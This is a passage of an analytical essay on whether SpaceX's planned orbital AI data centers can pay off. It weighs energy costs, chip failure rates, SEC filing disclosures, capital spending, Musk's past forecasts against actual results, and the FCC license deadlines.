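He starts by pointing out that energy is a small share of the cost. If the price of power doubled, the cost of running an older Nvidia GPU would rise 7 percent, from about $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. AI companies would barely notice, because the GPU's work is worth much more than the extra ten cents.

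Patel's main objection is that chips would lose working time. He says that about 15 percent of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs need attention after installation, which can mean plugging them in again or sending them back to the manufacturer. Musk answers that chips seldom fail once they have survived an initial test period. Patel replies that testing the chips on Earth, taking the system apart, launching it and switching it on again would take months. A six-month delay uses up a tenth of a chip's five-year life, and it is the most valuable tenth because computing is scarcest now.

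Kyber Galaxy may weaken this objection somewhat. If SpaceX installs a complete, tested unit in the satellite, it won't have to take the computer apart. But it would still have to wait for a satellite and a rocket before launching the unit.

Patel also expects chip factories, not power plants, to limit AI for the rest of the decade. He estimates that the factories could produce about 200 gigawatts of chips a year by 2030, while the world could learn to add as much as a terawatt of power a year. He thinks orbit would become attractive only after chips stopped being scarce, perhaps around 2035, and land and energy became much harder to get. Because chips are scarce, he expects manufacturers to push more power through each square millimeter of chip. Doubling that power might yield 20 percent more output from the same factories, but it would require more elaborate cooling, which is harder to provide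 in orbit.

Three months later, his own firm was slightly more optimistic. Nishball and colleagues wrote that the first large orbital data centers could appear around the turn of the decade, well before parity. The two views differ by a few years at most. Musk forecasts, according to TechRadar, that SpaceX's monthly deployments of computing in orbit will probably overtake monthly deployments on the ground around the end of 2028, and neither view supports that.

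That forecast is very hard to believe even if it covers only SpaceX's own data centers. The company plans to add about 10 gigawatts of computing on the ground in 2027. Matching that pace in orbit would take about 5,600 satellites a month. If the satellites weigh 40 kilograms per kilowatt and Starship carries 100 tons per flight, it would have to fly 11 times a day.

### What SpaceX told investors

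In documents filed before it sold shares, SpaceX warned that its orbital computing plans involve "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies, and may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* contrasts the warning with Musk's statement at Davos in January that the idea was a "no-brainer" achievable within two to three years.

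The contrast is striking but proves little. As The Star explains, US law requires companies to list their risks, and the lists protect them from later lawsuits. A company with a sound plan would publish similar warnings.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states more specifically that "AI compute satellites at scale need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling." Without it, SpaceX says, it could still deploy early satellites, but more slowly and at higher cost. This agrees with the independent estimates, so SpaceX has told investors itself that the economics depend on something it hasn't yet achieved.

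Elsewhere in the same document, SpaceX describes "potentially millions of satellites" that would handle AI work at "far greater scale and efficiency" than computers on Earth. An investor who read the whole document would have seen both the promise and its condition.

### Where the money goes

Spending is better evidence of intent than speeches or warnings. SpaceX invested $20.7 billion in buildings and equipment in 2025, including $12.7 billion for AI. In the first quarter of 2026, it invested $10.1 billion, including $7.7 billion for AI. The filing describes this as infrastructure that starts on Earth "with the goal of extending to space", but does not list investment in orbital computing separately. SpaceX also spent about $3 billion on Starship research and development in 2025, but Starlink and NASA's missions need that rocket anyway.

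SpaceX also earns AI income on the ground. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter because of computing leases, Grok, the acquisition of the coding company Cursor, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. That was just over half of total revenue, which *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) puts at $14.6 billion. SpaceX has a large AI business because it rents computers to other companies, though Bode may be right that Grok trails its competitors.

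These figures fit a company that runs its main AI business on Earth and treats orbit as a long-term bet. There is some evidence of real work on Starmind. Hively (2026), in *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project*, reported the choice of chips in August, and by December Nvidia had presented a computer designed for the satellites. An order for thousands of those computers, or a factory able to build thousands of satellites a year, would be much stronger evidence. So would a customer's contract to buy computing in orbit at a stated price.

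### Deadlines and results

Musk has a long record of forecasting dates that turn out to be too early. The table compares some of his forecasts with what happened and includes two from the June filing.

| Forecast | Date of forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Heavy flies in about 2013 | 2011 | First flight in 2018 |
| Starship reaches orbit within six months | September 2019 | Reached orbit in September 2026 |
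| Starship starts delivering cargo to orbit in the second half of 2026 (filing) | June 2026 | First delivery on 28 September |
| Starship flies at least once a day in about a year | August 2026 | In October, Musk forecast two flights a week for the second half of 2027 |
| First orbital AI satellites "as early as 2028" (filing) | June 2026 | SpaceX now plans the first for late 2027 |

The forecasts in the filing have held up better so far, though there are only two and one is still open. In October, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) reported the earlier date for the satellites. That same month, Musk cut his forecast of Starship's flight rate for late 2027 to less than a third of his August figure.

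SpaceX eventually flew both rockets in the table. If Starmind were delayed by five years, as Falcon Heavy was, the first satellite would launch in 2032, a year before the FCC's first deadline. The claim that orbit will soon be the cheapest place for AI computing would be wrong, but SpaceX would keep its license.

Musk's largest forecast is much further from anything SpaceX has done. Nishball and colleagues quote his February prediction that within five years SpaceX would launch "a few hundred gigawatts per year" of AI. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, 200 gigawatts would weigh 8 million tons. By the end of March 2026, SpaceX had put about 7,400 tons into orbit in total, less than a fifth of the weight of a single gigawatt.

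### The replies to the skeptics

SpaceX's defenders can point out that skeptics have been wrong about the company before. SpaceX says in the filing that many people considered landing an orbital rocket impossible until it landed one in December 2015. It has since reflown one Falcon 9 booster 34 times, and since 2023 it has launched more than 80 percent of the world's mass to orbit each year. Starlink, which also needed thousands of satellites and cheap launches, had 10.3 million subscribers by March. In 2025 SpaceX's Connectivity segment, which is mostly Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion on revenue of $11.4 billion.

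This record is the best reason to reject the claim that Starmind can't happen. SpaceX has turned an unproven rocket into a routine one and used it to build a profitable constellation larger than any other. It has the factories, operating experience and relay network that a new competitor would have to acquire. It also launches its own satellites at cost, so it could profit at a launch price that would ruin a rival.

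SpaceX's record on price is less reassuring. NASA estimated that launching on the first Falcon 9 cost about $2,700 per kilogram in 2010, before SpaceX had reused any booster. Today's list price is more than $3,100 per kilogram. Reuse lowered SpaceX's costs and made frequent launches possible, but customers got little of the saving. Starlink also sells internet access where cables are expensive or absent, while Starmind would mostly sell the same computing that customers can already get on Earth.

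Other companies are also investing in orbital computing, which is hard to explain if it is only a way to raise SpaceX's share price. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Google planned to launch a prototype in 2027, and the first one flew early, in October 2026. Starcloud has applied to operate 88,000 orbital data centers, according to the American Astronomical Society (AAS, 2026). Blue Origin also has a program, and Nvidia has designed hardware for orbit.

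Their involvement shows that serious engineers consider the idea worth testing, but not that they expect it to be cheap soon. Google's prototype has about as much power as a hair dryer, Starcloud has only applied for permission, and Nvidia earns money on every chip it sells for orbit. A large company that sees even a one-in-ten chance of computing moving to space can sensibly run a small experiment to avoid falling behind competitors.

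Some skeptics have competing interests. TechRadar notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called orbital data centers "ridiculous" under current conditions, but his company competes directly with SpaceX's AI business.

### Why a license for a million satellites is weak evidence

A plan can be heavily oversold and still lead to something real. By 2019 SpaceX had filed plans for about 42,000 Starlink satellites. It has just over 11,000 in orbit today, but Starlink has still become a profitable business.

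Starmind could develop in the same way on a smaller scale. At the 2026 price of about $20 million per satellite, 100 satellites would cost $2 billion, or about a seventh of SpaceX's revenue in one quarter. They would provide 15 megawatts, which is little by AI standards but enough to measure how often chips fail. SpaceX can afford that even if the satellites never pay for themselves. A full constellation at the same price would cost $20 trillion, so whether SpaceX continues depends on how far the price falls.

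The license sets a maximum and includes no finding about cost, so it is little guide to where between those two numbers SpaceX will stop. An operator unsure how many satellites it will need has good reason to request a high number, because a larger system would otherwise need another application. Emerald Book calls the million-satellite figure a "regulatory placeholder", and the critics are probably right about this.

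A very high number does have one drawback for SpaceX, because the later deadlines are percentages of the total. The company needs 100,000 satellites in orbit by November 2035. Rising (2026), in *About those one million satellites*, reads the order as canceling the license if SpaceX misses any deadline. On that reading, SpaceX could have 50,000 working satellites in 2035, by far the largest computing system ever put in orbit, and still have to ask the FCC for more time or a new license.
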